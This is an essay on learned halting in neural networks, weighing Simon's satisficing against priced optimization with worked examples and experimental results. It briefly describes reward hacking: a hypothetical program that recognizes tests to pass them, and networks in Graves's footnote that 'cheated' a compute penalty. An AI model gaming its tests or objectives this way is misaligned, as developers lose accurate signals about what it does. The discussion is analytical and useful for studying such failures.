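# Learned halting in neural networks: maximizing under a compute price or stopping at "good enough"?

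## The claim that learned stopping is maximization one level up

Learned halting is the ability of some neural networks to vary how much computation they do on an input before they answer. Most networks do a fixed amount on every input. A network with learned halting has a halting policy, a rule learned in training that determines at each step whether the network keeps computing or answers. The best-known methods for producing such a rule are adaptive computation time, its probabilistic successor PonderNet, and training reasoning models with a penalty on long outputs.

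A network that learns when to stop might take three steps on an easy question and nine on a hard one. It could have continued in both cases, and a tenth step might have improved the second answer a little. An observer could fairly say that the network stops when its answer is good enough, which economists and psychologists call satisficing and usually contrast with maximizing. But one can argue that the network is still a maximizer, because an optimization process that penalized computation produced its stopping rule. On this view, the maximizing happens one level up, in the choice of a stopping rule rather than the choice of an answer.

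### How a network acquires a stopping rule

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the simplest case, a training algorithm runs the network on an example with a known right answer and computes the loss, a number that grows with the error. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. Nobody writes the rule the network ends up following by hand, and it is often hard to work out from the parameters.

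Some networks work in recurrent steps: they apply the same calculation again and again to an internal state, each time starting from the previous result. Adaptive computation time and PonderNet give such a network an extra output that governs when it stops. Left alone, training would have little reason to favor stopping early, so the designers add a compute price, the amount of loss that one more unit of computation adds. The simplest priced objective is

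total loss = task loss + λ × number of steps,

where λ is the compute price. Suppose that λ is 0.02, and that on the hard question the expected task loss falls from 0.90 after three steps to 0.30 after nine. The six extra steps cost 0.12 and save 0.60. If a tenth step would save only 0.01, and later steps less still, then nine is the best place to stop. On the easy question the task loss may already be 0.03 after three steps, with almost nothing left to gain, and there three is best. The real methods use more complicated sums than this one, but the trade-off is of this kind.

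Reasoning models are language models that write intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The model runs once for every token (a word or a piece of one) that it writes, so the length of the chain of thought is the usual measure of computation spent. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. A length penalty lowers the reward for longer outputs. Training raises reward and lowers loss, but apart from the sign, the two play the same role in what follows.

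### Simon's satisficer

The idea of satisficing comes from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wanted to replace the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his options, can rank all their consequences and can compute which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed that they often sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and take the first satisfactory option they find. The boundary is called the aspiration level. Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in 1956. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research, defines it as searching for an alternative that meets an aspiration level, without optimizing.

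The procedure can save a great deal of effort. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions, looking for a good move instead of the best one. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, and he found that examining fewer than a hundred was enough.

His other example is closer to the halting network. A person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. This was Simon's reply to the objection that any rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. In the same passage, he gave two explanations of where the $15,000 comes from. In psychological theory, it would be the seller's aspiration level, and in economic theory, the price at which the seller is indifferent between selling and not selling. Sellers with these two kinds of threshold look alike from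 the outside.

An aspiration level differs from a reservation value in where the threshold comes from. A reservation value is the threshold that is optimal for a given search cost and a given distribution of options. An aspiration level, in the strict sense, is a standard of "good enough" that is not derived from a calculation of costs and benefits. Simon suggested that an aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A threshold that changes with circumstances is therefore not proof of cost-benefit reasoning.

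Simon compared the two kinds of searcher in a 1978 passage quoted in *Satisficing Decision Procedure and Optimal Consumption-Leisure Choice* (Malakhov, 2012). The optimizing searcher stops when the marginal cost of search equals the expected marginal improvement in the available options. The satisficing searcher stops when "the best offer exceeds an aspiration level that itself adjusts gradually" to the offers received so far.

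In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) explained why he cared about the distinction. The economist George Stigler had analyzed buying a second-hand car as a search that continues until its cost equals its marginal return. Simon remarked that he had proved the same formal equivalence earlier, for the sale of a house. (He credited the proof to his 1956 paper, but it is in the appendix to his 1955 paper.) He objected that a person in a complicated situation cannot estimate these marginal quantities, whereas a satisficer needs only a standard and the next option. He granted that, in the long run, choice with adapting aspiration levels might be equivalent to optimal choice that takes search costs into account.

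### The three premises

The argument that a halting network only appears to satisfice runs as follows.

1. A stopping threshold can be the solution of a cost-benefit problem. Stopping at a threshold therefore does not show that a system is no maximizer.
2. Adaptive computation time, PonderNet and length-penalized training all optimize a priced objective.
3. A network trained on an objective is, in the sense that matters, a maximizer of that objective.

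It follows that the network maximizes a quantity in which its own computation figures as a cost, and that its satisficing is only apparent. (Where the objective is a loss, "maximizing" means making it as small as possible.)

No author appears to have defended all three premises together as one argument. The first premise is Simon's. His appendix shows that a house seller who knows the probabilities of future offers can compute the best acceptance price for each day. Malakhov also quotes Simon's 1972 remark that a satisficing procedure often becomes an optimizing one once a rule sets the aspiration level optimally. Simon's 1955 paper also offers a precedent for the talk of levels, since it distinguishes choosing rationally within given limits from setting those limits rationally. The second premise is an interpretation of the training methods. The third tends to appear as a manner of speaking,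 when people describe a trained network as minimizing its loss or seeking its reward.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but it only blocks the inference from "stops at a threshold" to "satisfices". It doesn't support the opposite inference, that the network maximizes. Simon's Nobel lecture makes a similar point about economics, citing Gary Becker, himself a proponent of maximizing models. Becker had argued in 1962 that under many decision rules, including irrational ones, people buy less of a good when its price rises, because the price change alters what they can afford. The falling demand curve was thus poor evidence that consumers maximize. Similarly, taking three steps on an easy question and nine on a hard one is poor evidence that a network maximizes, because a network that stopped whenever its estimated chance of being right passed 95 percent would show the same pattern without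 using a compute price.

Simon's 1955 paper also helps with the second premise, because it gives the conditions under which a satisficer's persistence could count as optimal or not. If payoffs and the costs of finding options were measurable in the same terms, one could add them in a weighted sum and speak of "the optimal degree of persistence". Simon's central claim was that organisms in general do not know these costs and have no set of weights for comparing the different things they want. A priced objective supplies this missing information, because the developer chooses λ, which fixes how much accuracy a step of computation is worth. This removes Simon's obstacle, at least for the training algorithm. It is less clear whether the obstacle is removed for the network, because λ is part of the training objective and the network usually does not receive its value when it runs.

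Most of the disagreement concerns the third premise, particularly the words "in the sense that matters". On a weak reading, they mean that the network behaves roughly as a maximizer of the priced objective would on inputs like its training data. On a stronger reading, they mean that the network keeps pursuing that objective when the inputs, the price or the value of a right answer change. Economists have argued over a similar distinction. Artinger and colleagues recall that Milton Friedman defended maximizing models by arguing that a theory's assumptions need only yield sufficiently accurate predictions. Simon wanted to know the process by which people decide. He distinguished how a limited organism should act from what would look rational "from the mountain-top of a more complete model". For the network, the developer has the more complete model, which includes λ and the loss.

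The same survey gives a reason to expect the two readings to diverge. When the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known, optimization sets the benchmark and satisficing typically does worse. When people cannot foresee the possible outcomes, or the problem is too large to compute, nobody can determine the optimum, and satisficing can beat more elaborate strategies. The survey is about people and organizations, but the distinction applies fairly well to neural networks. Training resembles the first situation because the compute penalty and the set of examples are fixed. Use after training can resemble the second, since users may ask kinds of questions that the examples never included. The network still applies the threshold that was close to optimal for the examples, although no calculation supports using it on the new questions.

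A model with an adjustable quantity can make almost any stopping point look optimal. Malakhov argues that a shopper who accepts a satisfactory price thereby equates the marginal cost of search (lost labor income) with its marginal benefit (money saved on the purchase). Some shoppers seem to be counterexamples, because they stop while further search would still save more than it costs. Malakhov replies that such a shopper may have a shorter time horizon (the time until the next purchase), which raises the cost of search until it equals the benefit. On this account, a man who buys an expensive suit at once and a man who waits for the sales are both optimal. One could likewise make a halting network's behavior look optimal by inventing a compute price to fit it. But the developer specified the network's actual price, so researchers can check whether the network stops where that price implies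 it should.

### What depends on the answer

The question matters because of a long-standing worry that AI systems will exploit gaps in their objectives. People seldom manage to write an objective that includes everything they want. A system that optimizes it weakly may still do roughly what they meant, while one that optimizes it strongly is more likely to find solutions that score well only because the objective left something out. Suppose the reward for a programming task is the number of tests the program passes. Moderate effort may produce a program that works, but a much longer search may find one that recognizes the tests and returns the expected outputs. Arguments that advanced AI could end in disaster often extend this pattern to far more powerful systems with much broader objectives.

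These arguments would lose much of their force if trained systems settled for "good enough", and networks with learned halting would be existing examples of systems that stop short of the extreme. The examples are much less reassuring if the three-premise argument is sound. In that case, the network stopped because the gain from another step did not justify the compute penalty, and a maximizer of the penalized objective would continue for longer as soon as the penalty was lowered or the reward for a right answer was raised.

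As Simon pointed out in his Nobel lecture, "settling" can also mean either finding the optimum for a simplified world or finding a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. He illustrated the first with a company that wants to keep production and employment steady while demand fluctuates. If one assumes that all its costs are quadratic functions, the best decision rule is linear and easy to compute. That rule is optimal for the simplified company but at best satisfactory for the real one. Exactly optimizing task loss plus a penalty per step would be settling in this first sense, since that objective is a simplified stand-in for what the developers want. It would not ease the worry about flawed objectives, which is that a system will find the optimum of a simplified world and then act in the real one.

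## When an optimal searcher stops at a threshold

The argument's first premise is that a stopping threshold can be the solution to a cost-benefit problem. Dean's lecture slides *Search and Satisficing* (2017) give a short proof, using the example of a buyer in a car lot. The buyer knows how quality varies across the lot but has to inspect a car to learn its value. Each inspection takes the same amount of time and effort, k. After each one, the buyer can take the best car seen so far or inspect another.

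### The reservation value

Suppose that only one car is left to inspect and that the best so far is worth ū. The last car helps only if its value u is higher than ū, and then it helps by u − ū. The buyer should therefore inspect it if the average gain, counting the cases without a gain as zero, is at least k. This average gain shrinks as ū rises, because fewer cars beat a good one and they beat it by less. At one particular value, u*, it exactly equals the cost:

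k = ∫ (u − u*) f(u) du, where the integral runs over all u above u*.

Here f(u) is the probability density, which describes how common each value is. The buyer should inspect the last car if the best one so far is worth less than u*, and stop if the best one is worth more. So u* is the reservation value.

Now suppose two cars are left. If the best so far is below u*, one more inspection is worth its cost even if the buyer stops afterwards, so the buyer should go on. If the best so far is above u*, the buyer will stop after the next car whatever its value, so that inspection would in effect be the last, and a last inspection is not worth k. The same reasoning applies to three or more cars. The buyer therefore keeps the same threshold throughout, regardless of the size of the lot, as a satisficer does. Dean warns that the result rests on rather specific assumptions, for instance that the buyer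 learns nothing about the distribution while searching.

If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the integral is (1 − u*)²/2, so u* = 1 − √(2k). A cost of 0.02 per inspection gives a reservation value of 0.8. One car in five is at least that good, so in a large lot the buyer inspects five cars on average. At a cost of 0.005, the reservation value is 0.9 and the buyer inspects ten cars on average.

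Raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering the cost, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of cost to stakes. Suppose every car becomes worth four times as much to the buyer, while an inspection still costs 0.02. Every possible gain is now four times as large, so the equation becomes 0.02 = 4 × (1 − u*)²/2, with u* still measured on the old scale from 0 to 1. Dividing both sides by four gives the equation for a cost of 0.005, so the buyer now holds out for a quality of at least 0.9. A satisficer who wanted a car of quality 0.8 would still accept any car that met that standard.

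The reservation value also depends on the distribution of options. It rises one for one with the average value, and it rises when values vary more around the same average, because the buyer can pass over the bad cars and take a good one.

### Thresholds on evidence

A halting network usually works on a single answer, and each further step may make that answer more reliable. This differs from a searcher that collects finished answers and keeps the best one. The closest problem in statistics is deciding between two hypotheses when each observation carries a penalty.

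In 1948, Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that stopping at a threshold is optimal when deciding between two hypotheses from independent observations with the same distribution. Their theorem concerns Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which calculates after each observation how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when this ratio crosses an upper or lower threshold. No other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof assigns a loss to each observation and each kind of mistake, and uses the fact that a pair of thresholds on the evidence then minimizes the expected total loss.

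Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and each observation points to the right one 70 percent of the time. The ratio depends only on the lead, which is the number of observations favoring one answer minus the number favoring the other. A searcher can stop at a lead of 1, 2, 3 or more. The table gives the error rate and average number of observations for each choice, both for this question and for a harder one whose observations are right 60 percent of the time.

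| Lead at which the searcher stops | Easier question: errors | Easier question: observations | Harder question: errors | Harder question: observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 1.0 | 40.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 15.5% | 3.4 | 30.8% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 7.3% | 6.4 | 22.9% | 8.1 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 9.3 | 16.5% | 13.4 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 12.1 | 11.6% | 19.2 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 14.8 | 8.1% | 25.2 |

Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and each observation a penalty of 0.02. On the easier question, the best policy is to stop at a lead of 3, which gives an expected penalty of 0.073 + 0.02 × 6.4, or about 0.20. Stopping at a lead of 2 or 4 gives about 0.22. If the penalty per observation falls to 0.005, the best lead is 5.

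On the harder question, at a price of 0.02, the best lead to stop at is only 2, which leaves the searcher 69 percent sure. The observations are so weak that more confidence doesn't justify making more of them, and an optimal searcher who knows this makes fewer observations on the harder question than on the easier one. A searcher who always wants to be 90 percent sure behaves the same way as the optimal searcher on the easier question, stopping at a lead of 3. On the harder question, the 90 percent rule requires a lead of 6, which takes about 25 observations, compared with about 4 for the optimal searcher.

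### What one threshold can show

The first premise is therefore true. Something close to its converse is also true, since almost any fixed threshold is optimal at some price. In the car lot with evenly spread values, any threshold t between 0 and 1 is the reservation value when each inspection costs (1 − t)²/2. In the evidence example, a lead of 3 on the easier question is best at any price between about 0.014 and 0.028. An observer who sees a buyer stop at 0.8 can't tell whether the buyer calculated that threshold from an inspection cost of 0.02 or simply wanted a car of that quality.

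Malakhov explains why shoppers stop early in this way, by adding a price after the fact. Simon (1978) gave another example in *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*, where economists observe that people buy insurance and then assume an aversion to risk that makes buying it reasonable.

A developer might hope to avoid prices altogether by asking for the least computation that keeps the average loss at or below some level ε. This sounds like satisficing, because ε is a standard of "good enough". Mathematically, though, it is nearly the same problem as before. The usual way to minimize one quantity while holding another below a limit is to add a multiple of the second to the first:

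average steps + μ × (average loss − ε).

The Lagrange multiplier μ is set so that the solution just meets the limit. Dividing the expression by μ and dropping the constant gives average loss + (1/μ) × average steps, which is an objective with a compute price of 1/μ. A stricter limit on the loss means a larger μ and therefore a lower compute price.

For example, suppose the searcher may be wrong on at most 5 percent of the easier questions. A lead of 3 gives too many errors and a lead of 4 gives fewer than necessary. The cheapest policy that meets the limit picks between them at random, using a lead of 3 about 43 percent of the time. The same policy is optimal at a price of about 0.014 per observation, where the two leads have equal total costs. (If a searcher can't randomize and the trade-off between loss and steps is uneven, some limits have no price that matches them exactly.)

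This argument depends on the limit applying to average loss, which lets the searcher do badly on some questions and make up for it on others, wherever that saves the most computation. Simon's satisficer instead applies its standard to the option at hand. Suppose that half of the questions are easier and half are harder, and that the searcher has to be at least 80 percent sure of every answer. It then needs a lead of 2 on the easier questions and 4 on the harder ones, and averages 8.4 observations with a 16.0 percent error rate. Stopping at a lead of 3 on every question would reduce the average to 7.3 observations and the error rate to 15.1 percent, but the searcher would be only 77 percent sure of its answers to the harder questions, which is below the standard.

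No single price would lead an optimal searcher to follow the 80 percent rule. The rule stops at a lead of 2 on the easier questions, which is optimal only at prices between about 0.028 and 0.059, and at a lead of 4 on the harder ones, which is optimal only between about 0.008 and 0.012. These ranges do not overlap, so the rule can be presented as optimal only by inventing a different price for each kind of question. A standard that applies to each case, unlike one for average performance, therefore does not generally imply a single price.

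Researchers can tell a reservation value from a fixed aspiration level by changing the cost of searching, the stakes or the distribution of options. Only a reservation value moves in response, and they can often calculate by how much. They can apply this test to AI models as well as to people.

### Aspiration levels that move

The test is less decisive if aspiration levels adjust to experience, as Simon expected. His house seller, who doesn't know the probabilities, starts with a high acceptance price and revises it up or down as offers arrive. Artinger and colleagues report that used-car dealers do something similar. In one study of an online market, almost all the dealers set a high initial price, kept it for a fixed period and then cut it, usually by a predetermined margin, until the car sold. Two nearly identical cars on one lot could have different prices only because one had been there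 longer. Dealers in densely populated areas with many competitors waited less time before cutting. The dealers' thresholds therefore varied sensibly with market conditions even though they were following a routine.

Some optimal rules also depend on experience. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews candidates one at a time in random order and has to accept or reject each on the spot. The employer wants the best of all the candidates but can only rank those seen so far. The best policy is to reject roughly the first 37 percent and then take the first candidate who beats all of those. The threshold is the best candidate in the initial sample, so it varies with the sample.

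The timing and size of a threshold's movement can still help distinguish an optimal searcher from a satisficer. Suppose that a buyer in the car lot learns that inspections now cost 0.005 instead of 0.02. An optimal buyer raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 before seeing another car. A satisficer whose aspiration level depends on past finds has no reason to change it until there are new finds. A run of bad cars should lower this satisficer's threshold, but not that of an optimal buyer who already knows the distribution. Simon did suggest that one might measure the difficulty of exploration partly by the cost of information. An aspiration level that depended on this measure would respond to cost, though not necessarily by the optimal amount.

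### The costs of optimizing

Simon objected to treating satisficing as optimization with search costs included, and his objection applies even to his own example of a house seller. The best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and setting the best prices from then on. The seller finds it by working backwards from the last day. If one offer arrives each day and offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller should accept anything on the last day, at least 0.5 on the day before, and at least 0.625 on the day before that. Calculating these prices requires "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of all later offers.

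The calculation also takes effort. Deciding whether it is worth that effort is a second optimization problem, which takes more effort to solve and so raises a third. Artinger and colleagues attribute this infinite regress objection to Conlisk's *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). At some point, the searcher has to adopt a procedure without having shown that it is optimal.

The regress is a serious problem for the claim that a person optimizes while searching, but less so for the claim that an earlier process selected the person's rule. People make the second kind of claim about halting networks. A network does not have to calculate a threshold if training has already found one. But the regress then applies to the developers, who have to decide how long to train and what compute price to set. They often settle both by trial and error.

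Artinger and colleagues also explain why satisficing can do better when nobody knows the distribution of options. A threshold calculated from an estimated distribution will be wrong if the estimate is wrong. Elaborate strategies usually have more quantities to estimate, so they are more sensitive to chance variation in the sample. A simple rule may be systematically off, but it changes less from one sample to the next, which can make it more accurate overall when there is little data. One such rule predicts that customers will buy again only if their last purchase was within a set number of days. Across 60 datasets, it was the best single method, ahead of logistic regression and a more complex machine-learning method. Another study they cite, on when taxi drivers end their shifts, found that hourly earnings were barely predictable and that a rule of stopping after a fixed number of hours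 or a fixed income fit most drivers' behavior better than the utility models did.

Artinger and colleagues also cite a comparison on 63 datasets in which simple rules did well with small samples but lost their lead as the samples grew. Halting networks usually train on many examples, so the advantage of simple rules should be small on familiar inputs.

### Experiments on people

Bhatia, He and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Models of Optimal Sequential Search with Recall*, varied the cost of search directly. Participants saw 35 boxes, each containing between 100 and 999 gems, with every number equally likely. Opening a box cost a fixed number of gems, shown on screen from the start of the round. Over 80 rounds, this cost took eight values from 1 to 50. The optimal threshold is 958 gems at the lowest cost and 700 at the highest. This again fits the square-root formula, since a fiftyfold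 rise in cost puts the threshold about seven times as far from the top of the range.

Participants opened more boxes when boxes were cheap. A fixed threshold that ignored cost was the best model for only 7 percent of participants in one experiment and 2 percent in the other. This is good evidence against fixed aspiration levels in this task. But the optimal thresholds, calculated from the gems alone, were the best model for only 0 and 4 percent. Participants opened fewer than four boxes on average, while the optimal policy would have opened about ten.

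Bhatia and colleagues obtained much better fits by allowing for random error and giving each participant an aversion to risk and a private cost of effort. For the median participant, the effort cost was worth about 3 gems per box in one experiment and 5 in the other. They conclude that people search optimally given these traits. This raises the difficulty Simon described, because they inferred the traits from the same behavior the traits are supposed to explain. An earlier experiment they cite measured risk aversion separately, with lotteries, and found no relation to how people searched. They reply that people's attitudes to risk differ from task to task, which may be true but makes the optimal model harder to refute.

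Thresholds are even harder to study when only the final choice is visible. Dean points out that any choice is consistent with satisficing if the order of search can vary, because every option might have been good enough and the person might have happened to see the chosen one first. Caplin, Dean and Martin found a way to observe the intermediate steps in their 2011 paper *Search and Satisficing*.

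Their subjects, students at New York University, chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 dollar amounts. Each amount was written in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions, so working out its value took effort. The students knew the distribution from which the values were drawn. In a standard version of the task, 22 students had unlimited time and still missed the best option in 38 percent of rounds. In the main version, 76 students were paid according to the option they had selected at a random moment within two minutes, so it made sense to keep the best option found so far selected at all times. The sequence of selections showed which options a student had found and judged not good enough.

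Most students examined options one by one and switched when they found a better one. Caplin and colleagues estimated, for each type of list, the value above which students stopped searching. These thresholds correctly classified between 78 and 90 percent of the decisions to stop or continue, compared with 50 percent by chance. The estimated thresholds were as follows.

| Options on the list | Three operations per sum | Seven operations per sum |
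|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

The thresholds were lower for the longer sums at every list length, as they should be under the optimal rule if longer sums cost more to work out. But the thresholds were also higher for longer lists, and under the optimal rule list length should make no difference. The standard version showed the same pattern, with thresholds for the short sums of $10.05 on lists of 10 and $16.38 on lists of 40. The sums were equally hard in both cases, but given the distribution of values, the lower threshold would be optimal if working out a sum cost about 32 cents, and the higher one if it cost about 6 cents.

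Because the payment moment was random, a better find became less likely to count as a round went on, so an optimal searcher should gradually lower its threshold. Caplin and colleagues found no sign of this. A falling threshold conflicted with 32 percent of the comparisons that could test it, compared with 24 percent for a constant threshold.

Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have been satisficing for Simon's original reason, using a rule of thumb that does tolerably well in many environments. In ordinary life, searching longer through a large selection also teaches people what is available, and the students may have brought this habit into the laboratory, where they already knew the distribution. The results fit best with an aspiration level that adapts roughly to circumstances, and they are hard to reconcile with a fixed aspiration level or an exact reservation value.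 If the experimenters had varied only the difficulty of the sums, the students would have looked like optimal searchers.

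## Adaptive computation time: a price the training only approximates

According to the second premise, the main methods for learned halting optimize an objective that penalizes computation. Graves's *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) introduced adaptive computation time, the method from which most of the others descend. Graves wanted a network to take the fewest steps needed to solve each problem. Finding that minimum in general would amount to solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so he added a penalty on computation time to the loss. He compared the network to a person balancing accuracy against speed under time pressure.

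Adaptive computation time uses a training objective that adds a penalty for computation to the task loss. But training doesn't follow the true gradient of this objective, and the resulting networks often fail to minimize it.

### The stopping rule

A recurrent network usually applies its calculation once to each item of its input. Adaptive computation time lets it repeat the calculation before moving on. After each step n, the output that governs stopping, called the halting unit, produces a halting score hₙ between 0 and 1. The network adds up the scores and stops at the first step N where the sum reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01. The remainder is whatever the scores before the last step leave over:

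R = 1 − (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ₋₁), with n = N.

The answer is a weighted average of the outputs from all N steps. Each step before the last has its halting score as its weight, and the last step has R, so the weights add up to 1. The network averages its internal states in the same way before it reads the next item. The ponder cost of an item is N + R, and the full objective is

total loss = task loss + τ × (sum of N + R over all items),

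where τ is the compute price. Some examples for a single item:

| Halting scores | Steps N | Remainder R | Ponder cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 | 3 | 0.20 | 3.20 |
| 0.45, 0.55 | 2 | 0.55 | 2.55 |
| 0.45, 0.53, 0.6 | 3 | 0.02 | 3.02 |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 2 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| 0.1, 0.95 | 2 | 0.90 | 2.90 |

In the first row, the scores add up to 0.8 after two steps, so the network takes a third step. The three outputs have weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

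The threshold of 1 − ε applies to the accumulated score, not to the quality of the answer, so it isn't an aspiration level. Figurnov, Collins and colleagues (2016), who adapted the method to image networks in *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks*, write that computation stops once the features become "good enough", but the algorithm doesn't measure how good they are. The scores are related to quality only if training makes them so. For example, a halting unit that always produced 0.2 would stop every run after five steps.

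### What the gradient leaves out

Graves would have preferred to penalize N alone. But N is a whole number that usually stays the same when the parameters change slightly, so its gradient is usually zero and can't guide training. He penalized N + R instead, because R changes smoothly as long as N stays the same, and N + R is never less than N.

This sum is an uneven measure of computation. The last two runs in the table both take two steps, yet one costs 2.10 and the other 2.90. The three-step run in the third row costs only 0.12 more than the second of these. The cost also jumps whenever N changes. Raising the second score from 0.53 to 0.55 turns the third row into the second, which saves a whole step and lowers the cost by 0.47. (An earlier version of Graves's paper wrongly described the cost as smooth, until several readers pointed out the jumps.)

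Training ignores the jumps. It treats N as a constant and minimizes R, so in this example the gradient registers a saving of 0.02 instead of 0.47. For every step before the last, the gradient with respect to its halting score is

(change in task loss per unit of weight moved from the last step to this one) − τ.

Training therefore raises an early score if relying more on the early output would increase the task loss by less than τ per unit of weight. This tends to shorten runs when τ is high, because larger early scores reach the threshold sooner. But an optimal searcher would compare τ with the value of one more step, and the gradient contains no information about step N + 1 because the network never ran it.

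The gradient for the last step's halting score is zero. If a network stops after one step on every input, its first step is also its last, so the halting unit receives no gradient. Training then does not directly encourage a second step, even if one would be useful.

The loss penalizes the exact number of steps in one case, when every score before the last step is 0 and the last score is 1. R is then 1 and the ponder cost is N + 1, so the objective is task loss plus τ per step, apart from a constant. Graves expected training to drift toward this case, with all the weight on a single step. But the penalty discourages this, since lowering R means moving weight to earlier steps.

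### A loophole in the price of expected steps

In a footnote, Graves describes a variant that looks more faithful to the goal. It treats each halting score as the probability of stopping at that step if the network has not already stopped, and it penalizes the expected number of steps. Unlike N, the expected number has a gradient that training can follow. However, Graves reports that networks trained this way learned to "cheat".

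The networks set the first halting score just below the threshold, kept the following scores at zero, and produced a high score only after many more steps. Suppose the first score is 0.98, the next eight are 0 and the tenth is 1. The running sum reaches 0.99 only at step ten, so the network computes ten steps. But the probability of stopping is 0.98 at step one and 0.02 at step ten. The expected number of steps is therefore 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18.

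The answer was still a weighted average, in which the tenth output had a weight of only 0.02. The networks compensated by making their late outputs much larger than their early ones. If the tenth output is 500 times as large as the first, it contributes about ten times as much to the average. The answer then depends mainly on an output that took ten steps to compute, but the compute price is 1.18. Under Graves's final formula, the price of the same run would be 10.02.

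The footnote is good evidence that training can thoroughly optimize an objective that includes a compute penalty. It is also a small example of the worry about flawed objectives, because training reduced the penalized quantity without reducing the computation it was supposed to measure.

Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017) closed the loophole in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*. Their network samples its stopping step from the halting probabilities and uses only that step's output. If it stops after one step 98 percent of the time, 98 percent of its answers come from the first output, and enlarging the tenth output can't change them. Their objective is the expected log-probability of the right answer minus τ times the expected number of steps, so it penalizes expected steps directly.

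But random stopping is hard to train. They applied the method to image networks, with a separate stopping decision at each of 1,344 positions. REINFORCE, a standard technique that estimates the gradient by sampling, was too noisy to reach competitive accuracy with more than 84 decisions, so they trained on a smooth approximation of the random choice. Accuracy barely changed when they switched to real stopping decisions, which shows that the approximation was close.

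They also tested Graves's expectation that the weight would settle on a single step. They made networks trained with the older method stop and answer at the first step whose halting score exceeded 0.5. Accuracy fell by at least 5 percent, so these networks still relied on averaging. Networks trained with the new method lost almost no accuracy. The two methods balanced speed and accuracy about equally well, so the more faithful compute penalty produced a cleaner stopping rule without improving the trade-off.

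### Graves's experiments

Graves tested his method on four artificial tasks and one real one, training 20 networks at each of many prices.

In the parity task, the network receives 64 numbers at once, each 1, −1 or 0, and has to determine whether the number of ones is odd. Without adaptive computation time, the average error was almost 40 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With it, and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error was under 5 percent. In the more successful networks, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero inputs.

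At low prices, equally accurate networks had very different running times, and some used far more steps once more than about 32 inputs were nonzero. If two networks are equally accurate, the one that takes more steps isn't minimizing the priced loss. The training pressure against the extra steps was weak, because at a price of 0.0001 per step, ten of them add only 0.001 to the loss.

The logic task requires a network to apply one to ten logic gates in a row. Error fell from about 20 percent to almost zero when the compute price was 0.01 or lower. But some networks wasted computation, taking more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate. Networks limited to one step could handle about five gates before their error rose sharply.

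Addition looks much more like an optimal trade-off. Networks solved the task at every price tested, and for most of them the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of digits. At the highest prices, they took close to one extra step per digit, which is what Graves expected of an efficient method for long addition. A rule that stopped when the sum was finished would behave the same way, but networks trained at higher prices took fewer steps, as they should if training responds to the price.

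In the sorting task, the method reduced error from about 12 percent to 6 but used roughly nine times as much computation. Whether that was worthwhile depends on τ. Graves acknowledges as a weakness that the method's behavior is quite sensitive to τ, which he had to choose by hand, and PonderNet's designers later made the same complaint. He suggests that τ could be chosen in a more principled way if error and computation could be measured in the same terms, such as money. Simon set the same condition for speaking of an optimal degree of persistence.

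The last task was to predict the next character in Wikipedia text. Extra steps made little difference to accuracy, and the networks took few of them. They took more steps at spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. In one passage that Graves plots, the network took no extra steps on two ID numbers, although its predictions there were highly uncertain.

A rule that kept computing until it was confident would have spent a lot of time on those numbers, whereas an optimal searcher would not, because more computation can't make a random digit predictable. This is the paper's best evidence that halting depends on the value of further computation rather than on a fixed level of confidence. But the evidence comes from one network on a short stretch of text, and the network could instead have learned not to pause on digits.

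### Comparisons with a fixed number of steps

An adaptive network can run for any fixed number of steps by outputting a halting score of 0 at each step before the last and 1 at the last. If training minimized the task loss plus the compute penalty, an adaptive network should do about as well as, or better than, a fixed-step network that uses the same amount of computation.

In *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018) compared adaptive networks with networks that took a constant number of steps per item. They counted a task as solved at 98 percent accuracy. On parity, a network with two fixed steps solved the task in 22,000 training updates. The adaptive network that learned fastest needed 53,000, though it averaged slightly fewer steps (1.81). On addition, three fixed steps were enough, while the adaptive network that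 solved the task with the fewest steps averaged 5.08. They report one result per setting, and training times vary erratically, so the comparison of training speed is less reliable than the comparison of steps.

In their parity experiment at a price of 0.1, training clearly failed to minimize the total loss. The adaptive network took one step on every input and didn't solve the task. Guessing gives a task loss of about 0.69, and a one-step run has a ponder cost of 2, which adds 0.2 at this price, for a total of 0.89. A two-step run has a ponder cost of at most 3, which adds at most 0.3. If the network were right 98 percent of the time and suitably confident, its task loss would be about 0.10 and the total at most 0.40. The network with two fixed steps shows that such a solution existed. The missing gradient for one-step runs is a likely reason training did not find it.

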